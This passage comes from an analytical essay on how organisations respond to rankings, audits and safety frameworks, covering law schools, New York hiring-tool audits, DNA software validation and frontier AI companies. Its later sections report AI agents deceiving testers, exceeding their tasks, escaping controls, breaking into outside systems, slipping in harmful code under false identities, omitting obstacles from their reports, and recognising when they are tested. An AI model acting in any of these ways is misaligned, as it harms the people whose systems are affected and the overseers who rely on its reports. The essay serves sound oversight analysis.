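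Gerken had complained that U.S. News ignored deans' repeated calls to change its methods, according to IAALS's *Law Schools Pull Out of U.S. News Rankings* (2022). Within two months of the first withdrawals, U.S. News promised changes after speaking to more than 100 deans and other representatives, Bloomberg Law's *US News Alters Law School Rankings After Yale, Harvard Quit* (2023) reported. It would put less weight on the reputation surveys, which had made up 40 per cent of the score. It also agreed to give more credit for graduates who continued studying or took fellowships funded by their school, often in low-paid public-interest work, Higher Ed Dive reports, but Yale still refused to return.

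The withdrawal gave the schools some bargaining power, but it did not remove them from the ranking. The legal commentator David Lat writes in *The New U.S. News Rankings* that more than 60 schools eventually joined the boycott. U.S. News responded by relying on public data and its own surveys, so it no longer needed the schools' cooperation. Applicants could still compare Yale with Stanford, and a school that had stopped filling in the form could still lose students if its rank fell.

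The change in the formula may have made public-interest fellowships less damaging to a school's rank. Researchers could test whether schools responded by checking if they moved scholarship money back towards students in need. Yale stayed first for decades while keeping the programmes it said the ranking discouraged, so its complaint is better evidence that the pressure existed than that Yale gave in to it. Researchers would learn more from schools in the middle of the table.

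### Whose goal was displaced?

The law schools come fairly close to meeting the working test. They were training lawyers and helping some students pay for it before U.S. News ranked them, and interviewees described money and staff time moving towards what the rankings measured. The evidence is weakest on the third condition, because the interviews don't show how many poorer students lost a place or how much worse the careers advice became.

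In theory, law schools as a whole lose by using scholarships to compete for applicants with high scores. A scholarship may persuade an applicant to choose one school over another, but she would probably have studied law anyway. When every school offers these scholarships, they mostly compete for the same applicants, so the average score across all schools barely rises. The money they spend is no longer available for students who can't afford to study law without it. A single school can still gain by joining in.

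It is much less clear that the Ali Enterprises factory had a safety goal to displace. The company was in business to sell jeans, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it had a serious safety programme before buyers began asking for certificates. If it staged its inspections, it undermined the standard, as Volkswagen undermined the emissions test, but its own goal did not change. It would be displacement if a factory's safety manager used to run fire drills and now spent that time preparing records for auditors. To identify such a case, a researcher would need the factory's records from before the audits.

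Displacement might also occur at the brand. Staff responsible for finding safe suppliers could come to treat the number of certified suppliers as their goal. That would be surrogation, and it would become displacement if they stopped investigating the factories themselves. Short and colleagues' interviews point to a milder form of inattention. Managers at companies that hired auditors chose the auditing firm very carefully but mostly let it decide which auditors to send.

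### Firms with poor environmental ratings

Some investors use ratings to avoid buying shares in companies that pollute. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, found that firms with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms did. Most of the difference came from firms in highly regulated industries and firms with cheap ways to improve.

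A firm that looks bad after an unusually dirty year will probably do better the next year, even without a rating. Chatterji and Toffel partly dealt with this by using an abrupt expansion in the rating agency's coverage, which gave many firms their first rating at a time they had not chosen. Later research by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, described in Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*, found that rated firms cut toxic emissions further when more of their peers also had ratings. They used the pollution figures that firms must report to the government, so a firm could not lower its measured emissions by persuading the rating agency.

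The ratings agency KLD scored environmental "concerns" and "strengths" separately. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* found that the concerns summarised past performance fairly well, but the strengths did not accurately predict pollution or regulatory violations. A firm with a poor rating therefore usually had a real problem that it could fix. A law school that drops three places in a ranking by chance has no such problem, so money spent regaining them may not help its students.

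A good rating can lead a company to do less of what earned it the rating. In the early 1990s KLD labelled companies generous if they gave at least 1.5 per cent of their pre-tax profits to charity, hoping that the others would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that companies without the label did not respond, while those with it cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2 per cent of profits to about 1.5. The two groups' giving had differed for many years before the ratings, so the cut was probably not a return to normal after an unusually generous year.

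Lewis and Carlos think managers feared that investors would see the label as a sign of waste. Some companies may also have seen no reason to give much more than the label required, since giving above the threshold brought no extra reward. An average of about 1.5 per cent fits either explanation. The spread of individual companies' giving would be more informative, because companies that wanted to lose the label would have ended up below the threshold and those that wanted to keep it cheaply would have stopped just above.

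## Algorithm audits required by law or technical standard

New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of software that screens job applicants, and American forensic laboratories must test DNA software before they use it in criminal cases. Researchers have read some of these audits, which provide direct evidence of how people respond to such rules.

### What a bias audit calculates

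New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor to check the tool for bias, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial algorithms.

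Only employers have these duties, although most lease the software from a vendor. The auditor therefore often has no access to the model or its training data. Auditors are not allowed to have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays them, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members that the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides this by the rate of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8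 as evidence of adverse impact. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose 50 more people had applied in the example without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27, and their impact ratio 0.53. If it advanced them all, the women's rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6, which is higher than the men's. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for published audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group, though, and when the researchers assumed they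 had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Other tools give each applicant a score. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers often use a different cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, who are 15 men and 5 women. The impact ratio is 1 at the median and 0.33 for interviews, and the published audit would include only the first figure.

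The audit also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, and the decisions that recruiters make after seeing the tool's output. It doesn't test whether the tool picks people who do the job well. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that auditors left a fifth of the impact ratios out of their reports for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

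The rules on data are loose as well. An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could post an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores. Such scores can't reveal anything about how the tool treats real people. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

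### How many employers posted audits

Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that the Cybersecurity Law Report had found published results from only five companies. Wright and colleagues made the first systematic count in October and November 2023. They asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

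The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. A tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and of the 26 that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. An outsider can't check this, so a missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, had no such tool, or posted the report where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

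Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study led by Lara Groves, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Audit firms have a commercial interest in saying that many tools are biased, but they gain nothing by saying that clients withhold their reports.

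An employer with a bad audit result has a clear reason to withhold it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a federal discrimination case could cost much more, and a posted audit would be evidence against the employer. The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. Of these audits, 53 per cent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure of nine in 386 because each report contains many ratios. If those nine had been scattered at random among the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, about half the reports would have contained at least one.

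### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has mostly waited for complaints. But applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In a summary republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller attributes part of the problem to employers that neither disclosed their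 use of AI nor posted an audit. The 17 violations are unproven, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate.

Timko and Schmidt say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would probably gain from stricter enforcement.

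### Validating DNA software

Crime scene samples often contain DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software compares such a mixture with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did instead. The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 American laboratories use it and that it has featured in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

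Before a laboratory uses the software in casework, it must carry out a validation study to learn which kinds of sample the software can handle. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a standard for these studies, ASB 018. It requires laboratories to address the software's accuracy and three other properties:

- sensitivity, or how reliably it detects people who did contribute
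- specificity, or how reliably it excludes people who didn't
- precision, or how much the result varies when the software runs again on the same sample

The samples must represent the laboratory's real cases. The laboratory must also evaluate the settings its analysts choose, most importantly their estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these validation studies as audits. That stretches the usual meaning of "audit", because the laboratory is independent of the developer but not of its own analysts. The researchers examined the five reports in a public repository, all on STRmix. They listed every action the standard says a laboratory "shall" take, gave unclear wording its most permissive reading, and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy each requirement. All five reports could pass.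 The researchers then used the standard and its factsheet to work out what a validation was supposed to achieve, and compared the reports with that.

| Purpose | Requirement | What a report could do and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with its users | Evaluate the settings that analysts choose | Measure error rates using the true number of contributors |
| Test samples like those in real cases | Include samples that represent casework | Never state which samples the laboratory expects to analyse |
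| Judge the results against limits set in advance | "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Call the results "expected" without having stated an expectation |
| Stop analysts using the software where it is unreliable | No explicit requirement to set boundaries | Advise analysts to be cautious |

In real cases, analysts have to estimate how many people contributed to a DNA mixture. When New York City's laboratory validated a version of STRmix in 2021, its analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. In several of these 25, the software's result then wrongly favoured excluding someone who had contributed. The laboratories in Maryland and Palm Beach gave the software the true number, so their tests may well have understated the errors to expect in casework. Maryland's tests still had false negative rates of up to 16 per cent and false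 positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent, and the report concluded that the software had performed "as expected".

New York's report also claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain wrong results, but the laboratory did not test whether analysts could. The software's developers appear to have helped produce some of the reports. None of the five used the observed failures to rule out any type of sample.

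Jin and colleagues took the most permissive reading of the standard throughout, so they found what it could allow, which may differ from what an accreditation body would accept. The five reports are a small and possibly unusual sample of the about 100 that the researchers would expect to exist. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in criminal cases involving this software, so they know it well but may be inclined to look for its faults. The study assesses the quality of the tests and doesn't establish that the software gave a wrong answer in any particular case.

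### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for cases where an audit gives credibility to an inadequate system. One vendor in New York wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An audit firm declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court treated a DNA program's compliance with published standards, including those of the Academy's board, as a reason to let the jury hear the results.

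In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn that AI developers' internal audits easily become "safety-washing". They also distrust standards written by the industry, and propose an independent board that would revise the rules as the technology changes. Jin and colleagues' findings suggest that such a board would not be enough by itself, since ASB 018 came from a standards body whose procedures are meant to prevent any one interest from dominating.

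Audit washing misleads applicants, judges and other outsiders, but it doesn't by itself show that an organisation has displaced its own goal. An employer might skip the audit or commission one that measures little. It might also displace its goal by putting effort into the audit that would otherwise have gone into making its hiring fairer.

Some New York employers probably skipped required audits, judging by the Comptroller's review, but null compliance makes it impossible to say how many. The evidence that audits measured little is much stronger, because anyone can see what the published reports leave out. Several of the DNA validations come close to means-ends decoupling, much like the invented charity's unused client assessments.

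Neither regime has produced good evidence that audits drew effort away from fairness or accuracy. Three of the five DNA reports predate ASB 018 and could still pass it, so the standard seems to have required little change in the laboratories' work. That is a serious criticism of the standard, but it also suggests that the standard diverted little effort. In New York, an employer that used to test its software privately might have stopped for fear of creating evidence against itself, which would be displacement. Detecting this would require records of employers' bias testing from before July 2023.

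### Did weak audits lead to better ones?

Defenders of such rules argue that even a poor audit creates a public record and a market in which better audits can develop. Wright and colleagues criticise the law but partly agree. They think it is most likely to help by making employers measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it.

Without the record created by the law, Gerchick and colleagues could not have assembled their 116 audits or identified the problems with pooled data and missing applicants. But that record is fragile. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool and no longer needed an audit. Other employers replaced the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. The record for DNA software is even smaller, with five public reports more than five years after the standard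 appeared.

There is less evidence of a market for better audits. At least 11 firms have produced bias audits in New York, but nearly all the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues could compare with an earlier one used the same auditor and type of data as before. An employer has little reason to pay for a more thorough audit when a basic one satisfies the law and a bad result could end up in court. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas, describes software they built to streamline compliance with the law. The software should make the required tests cheaper, but it gives employers no new reason to go beyond them.

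Auditors have nevertheless learned from auditing under the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also set out its weaknesses to help other cities and states write better laws. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam and colleagues (2024) drew on their own audits under the law to argue that each requirement should let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion on whether the employer has met it. These ideas could improve later rules, but New York's employers don't have to follow them.

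Validation has had clearer effects in court, where federal judges in *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston* excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. Even an imperfect audit can therefore protect a defendant if it sets a limit that a judge can apply.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers gave up automated hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the city's law on them. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Giving up the tools removes any bias in the software, but applicants are better off only if the recruiters who replace it are less biased. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for recruiters.

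## Safety frameworks, reports and outside audits at frontier AI companies

New York's bias audits cover software built for one job, such as ranking applicants. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, can't list every use of their products in advance, so outsiders mostly ask how they manage the risks. A company usually answers with a safety framework, a published policy that links a model's abilities to the tests and safeguards it will apply. When it releases a new model, it also publishes a system card describing the model's test results and safeguards.

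Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Companies first wrote these documents voluntarily. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union then built on them, so some of those companies are now legally required to have one.

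### What outsiders require

| Source of the demand | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own frameworks | Test models for dangerous abilities and apply matching safeguards | Voluntary, and each company can revise its own |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose models and report on them | Duties began in August 2025 |
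| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework, protect whistle-blowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and a report on each model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits of compliance | Starts at the beginning of 2027, with annual audits from 2028 |
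| White House accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the most extensive duties apply to developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Even for a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law will therefore probably work more through reputation than through fines, as Bevan and Hamblin thought the English star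 ratings did.

New York has been preparing to enforce the law. It has opened a portal where large developers must register, and in November its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review the frameworks companies submit.

The federal government has asked for less. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord is a single page, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December. Each company is to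 hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By the end of January, it is to set minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

### Why displacement is hard to identify here

Some of these companies probably never had a safety goal for outside demands to displace. Nvidia grew by selling chips and Meta by selling advertising, and neither set out to make AI safe. If such a company published an empty safety report, it would mislead the public, as Volkswagen did, but the report would not displace a goal of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI are better cases because both named safety as a founding aim, although a founding statement is only an official goal in Kerr's sense.

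Commercial pressure can also produce the same signs as displacement. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers, and a year later only 15 still do research. If the other five moved to product work, competition is probably the cause, but if they now write reports for California and New York, the cause is the reporting rules. An outsider would see fewer research papers in both cases. The company might also have hired five new people to write the reports, in which case the rules raised its costs without reducing its research.

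The legal duties have had little time to affect companies. Researchers who studied the English star ratings had several years of records and could compare England with Scotland and Wales, whereas California's law is less than a year old, and New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect. Any displacement visible in 2026 would have to come mainly from the voluntary frameworks, the EU's rules, or companies preparing for upcoming laws.

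### Transparency scores and safety grades

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle.

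Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers added questions about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them after release. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies averaging 58 had kept the same scores and three newcomers averaging 20 had joined them, the average would have dropped to 49, half as far as it actually fell.

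The average score had risen from 37 to 58 between the first two editions, perhaps only because companies had learned to answer a familiar list of questions. If so, the new questions would have brought scores back down, much as the Kenyan pupils who did better on the district exam did no better on a separate one. Companies may also have become more secretive as competition increased. Comparing their answers to questions that appeared on both the old and new lists would help to separate these explanations.

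Companies that signed the EU's code of practice tended to score slightly higher. Signing may have made them more open, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

A company that had come to treat good reports as its real aim would publish more of them, so a fall in disclosure does not look like colonisation, whatever its cause. But the index measures only what a company publishes, so its scores don't show how seriously the company takes safety.

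Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, suggests that outsiders also find it hard to check what companies do publish. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), most notable models now come from industry. Companies most often provide them through an interface that limits what users can do, and rarely release their training code. Outside researchers therefore struggle to reproduce a company's results or test a model under conditions the company did not choose.

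The same survey counts 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. This rise is poor evidence about whether companies were putting less effort into safety, because far more people were using AI and some of the increase may reflect better reporting.

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C+ in its July 2026 safety grades. The institute's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. If the grades had put strong pressure on companies, they would probably have strengthened their published commitments, whatever they did in private. Law schools did whatever raised their U.S. News rank, but the AI companies seem to have accepted a worse grade in exchange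 for more freedom, which fits commercial pressure better than the pursuit of a score.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Of these changes, Anthropic's is the best documented. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) consisted mainly of conditional commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company also implied that it would pause development if it couldn't apply the safeguards in time. In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, which includes classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause.

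Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

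Anthropic also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of the later safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers from stealing a model "currently not possible". Anthropic doubted that it could meet such requirements alone.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. That supports the commercial explanation, but the company also defends staying competitive on safety grounds, arguing that if it paused while others carried on, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

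Michels argued that the survival of the German socialists' party organisation became an end in itself. Anthropic's position at the front of the industry is a means to safety that could become an end in the same way. Whether it has done so depends on how much the company's research and example reduce the risk from everyone's models, which is very hard to measure.

Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy, which more closely resembles the effects of targets elsewhere. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop training new models. The evidence was ambiguous, and the people interpreting it worked for Anthropic, so they had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the threshold. Job training centres under JTPA faced a milder version of this incentive when closing a few cases before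 July could lose them an award.

An incentive to misjudge the evidence doesn't prove that anyone misjudged it. Anthropic says that in unclear cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution. This claim has some support, since the company activated ASL-3 without proof that its models were dangerous. It also says it could have defined the later safety levels to make compliance easy, but decided that this would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP".

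In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. But they accept that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. They also think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

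They were still fairly positive about the revision on balance, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a new incentive to argue that its models added little risk. The company also left its existing safeguards in place and weakened only its promises for the future.

Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge is poor evidence that an outside measure displaced its goal. The company had written the thresholds itself, and when they became burdensome it abandoned them rather than pursue them at the expense of its goal.

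### Did the old policy divert safety work?

The years before the revision offer better evidence, because staff were then working to meet the policy's requirements. Anthropic credits the old Responsible Scaling Policy with making it develop increasingly accurate classifiers. The employee who led the revision thinks the company would not have blocked dangerous requests as reliably without the policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment made that help easier to get.

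His account of security is more mixed. The policy led staff to focus on stopping thieves from copying the company's models, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that, as a result, they put too little effort into less glamorous improvements that protect against many ordinary threats. More generally, he warns that rigid commitments can divert safety-minded employees into compliance work, and that people who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording without serving its purpose.

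The employee's account is the most direct evidence of displacement at a frontier AI company, but it is fairly weak. Anthropic had the goal of reducing risk before it wrote the policy, and he says effort then moved towards what the policy specified. Nobody has shown that the company ended up less secure overall. Protecting a model from theft is part of safety, and the policy also increased the company's capacity for security work. The employee had pressed for the revision for about a year, so he had reason to emphasise the old version's faults.

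It is also unclear how far outsiders were responsible. Anthropic chose its own requirements, so the pressure came partly from the organisation's own rules, as in Merton's account. But it had published them, and critics and employees treated them as promises, which made them hard to change even after some staff came to think they misdirected effort. A charity faces much the same difficulty when it wants a funder to amend a formula.

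Version 3.0 put less weight on any single requirement. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and reports its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its own staff use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept both the roadmap and the reports.

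Multitask theory suggests that weaker incentives of this kind should distort the work less, because staff can drop a listed goal for more useful work without stopping the company's next model. But these incentives may also do less good, because a department that cooperated on the classifiers when the company's plans depended on them might not hurry to meet a non-binding goal. Williams and Freund would have liked more binding commitments, such as a minimum staff or budget for the Roadmap's goals. That would protect the resources for safety and still let staff decide how best to use them.

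### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic has also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from the RSP, to meet its legal duties. A reader of Meyer and Rowan might suspect decoupling, with one document for inspectors and another for everyday use.

A more ordinary explanation is legal risk. If the law requires a company to publish a framework and then holds the company to it, the company has reason to promise the regulator only what it is sure it can deliver. It can put more ambitious goals in a voluntary document, where falling short is embarrassing but not illegal. Having two documents may then protect the ambitious goals, because the company's lawyers might remove them if there were only one.

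The arrangement would become harmful if staff worked to the legal document and treated the other as publicity. Comparing the two texts would reveal little about whether staff follow either one. Minutes of decisions to release a model would be better evidence, because they would show which requirements people discussed and whether any requirement had delayed a release.

The extra paperwork may be modest. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match what California's law and the EU's code already expect, so the same analysis could serve several purposes. But deadlines and details still differ between states, so companies could end up like the charity that had to classify its medical supplies differently for each of three funders, though they can afford the staff much more easily.

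The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has investigated several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. If a company publishes a safety promise and then breaks it, the promise might become evidence of deception. This could make companies more truthful, but it could also lead them to promise less, just as some New York employers apparently preferred not to post bias audits with bad results.

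### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's response to a bad safety test result is better evidence of its goals than what it publishes. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

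Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had not met the company's requirements for staying within a task, getting permission for certain actions and telling the user what it had done, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reports that the week before, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models after another model escaped its controls.

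These decisions are evidence against displacement. A company that cared only about its reports could have described the failures in a system card and released the model anyway. California's law requires disclosure but sets no minimum standard for a model's behaviour. OpenAI instead gave up a product it had nearly finished and delayed work on later ones.

They are weaker evidence of the effect of outside measures, because the tests that GPT-6.1 failed were OpenAI's own. The company also had commercial reasons for caution. Few customers want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done. In July many of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another public failure could have been very expensive.

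OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Communication with the user was one area where GPT-6.1 had failed. Without GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI had largely fixed the fault or relaxed the requirement. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its scores harder to interpret. OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses, which it would have been less likely to do if it had only wanted a flattering report.

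The British government's AI Security Institute tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents took real actions the researchers had not authorised. UA.News reports that in one of the worst runs an agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute thought some of its tasks had been difficult or impossible to complete as intended, which may have encouraged the agents to look for other ways.

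OpenAI says it is reviewing how it defines high-risk tests, isolates its systems and monitors its agents. If it changes these practices because of outside findings, that will be evidence that external checks improved its safety work. Announcing a review is much weaker evidence, since a company can do that without changing anything.

Another incident supports the case for compulsory reporting. In June an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending gained access to a government statistics service and then to three more government systems. Australian authorities complained that the company took almost three months to tell them. California allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. This incident may not have met either state's definition. But a government can't check its systems for damage until it knows about the intrusion, so in a case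 like this reporting is part of the safety work.

### Who pays the auditor and who grants access

An auditor of a frontier AI company needs access as well as money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on publicly available information and products. When a company allows more access, it usually negotiates a special contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The company can then strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

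An evaluator can depend on an AI company for access to models even if a charitable foundation pays the evaluator's staff. Only OpenAI can let a researcher study an unreleased OpenAI model, so a researcher who needs that access has reason to stay on good terms with the company, as resource dependence theory would predict.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

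| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the whole company as well as its models | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust and a wider range of systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
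| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Only the highest level would reliably catch a company that staged its audit, as a former worker said the Ali Enterprises factory did with its fire extinguishers. For now, a reader of even a good AI audit has to trust the company to some degree.

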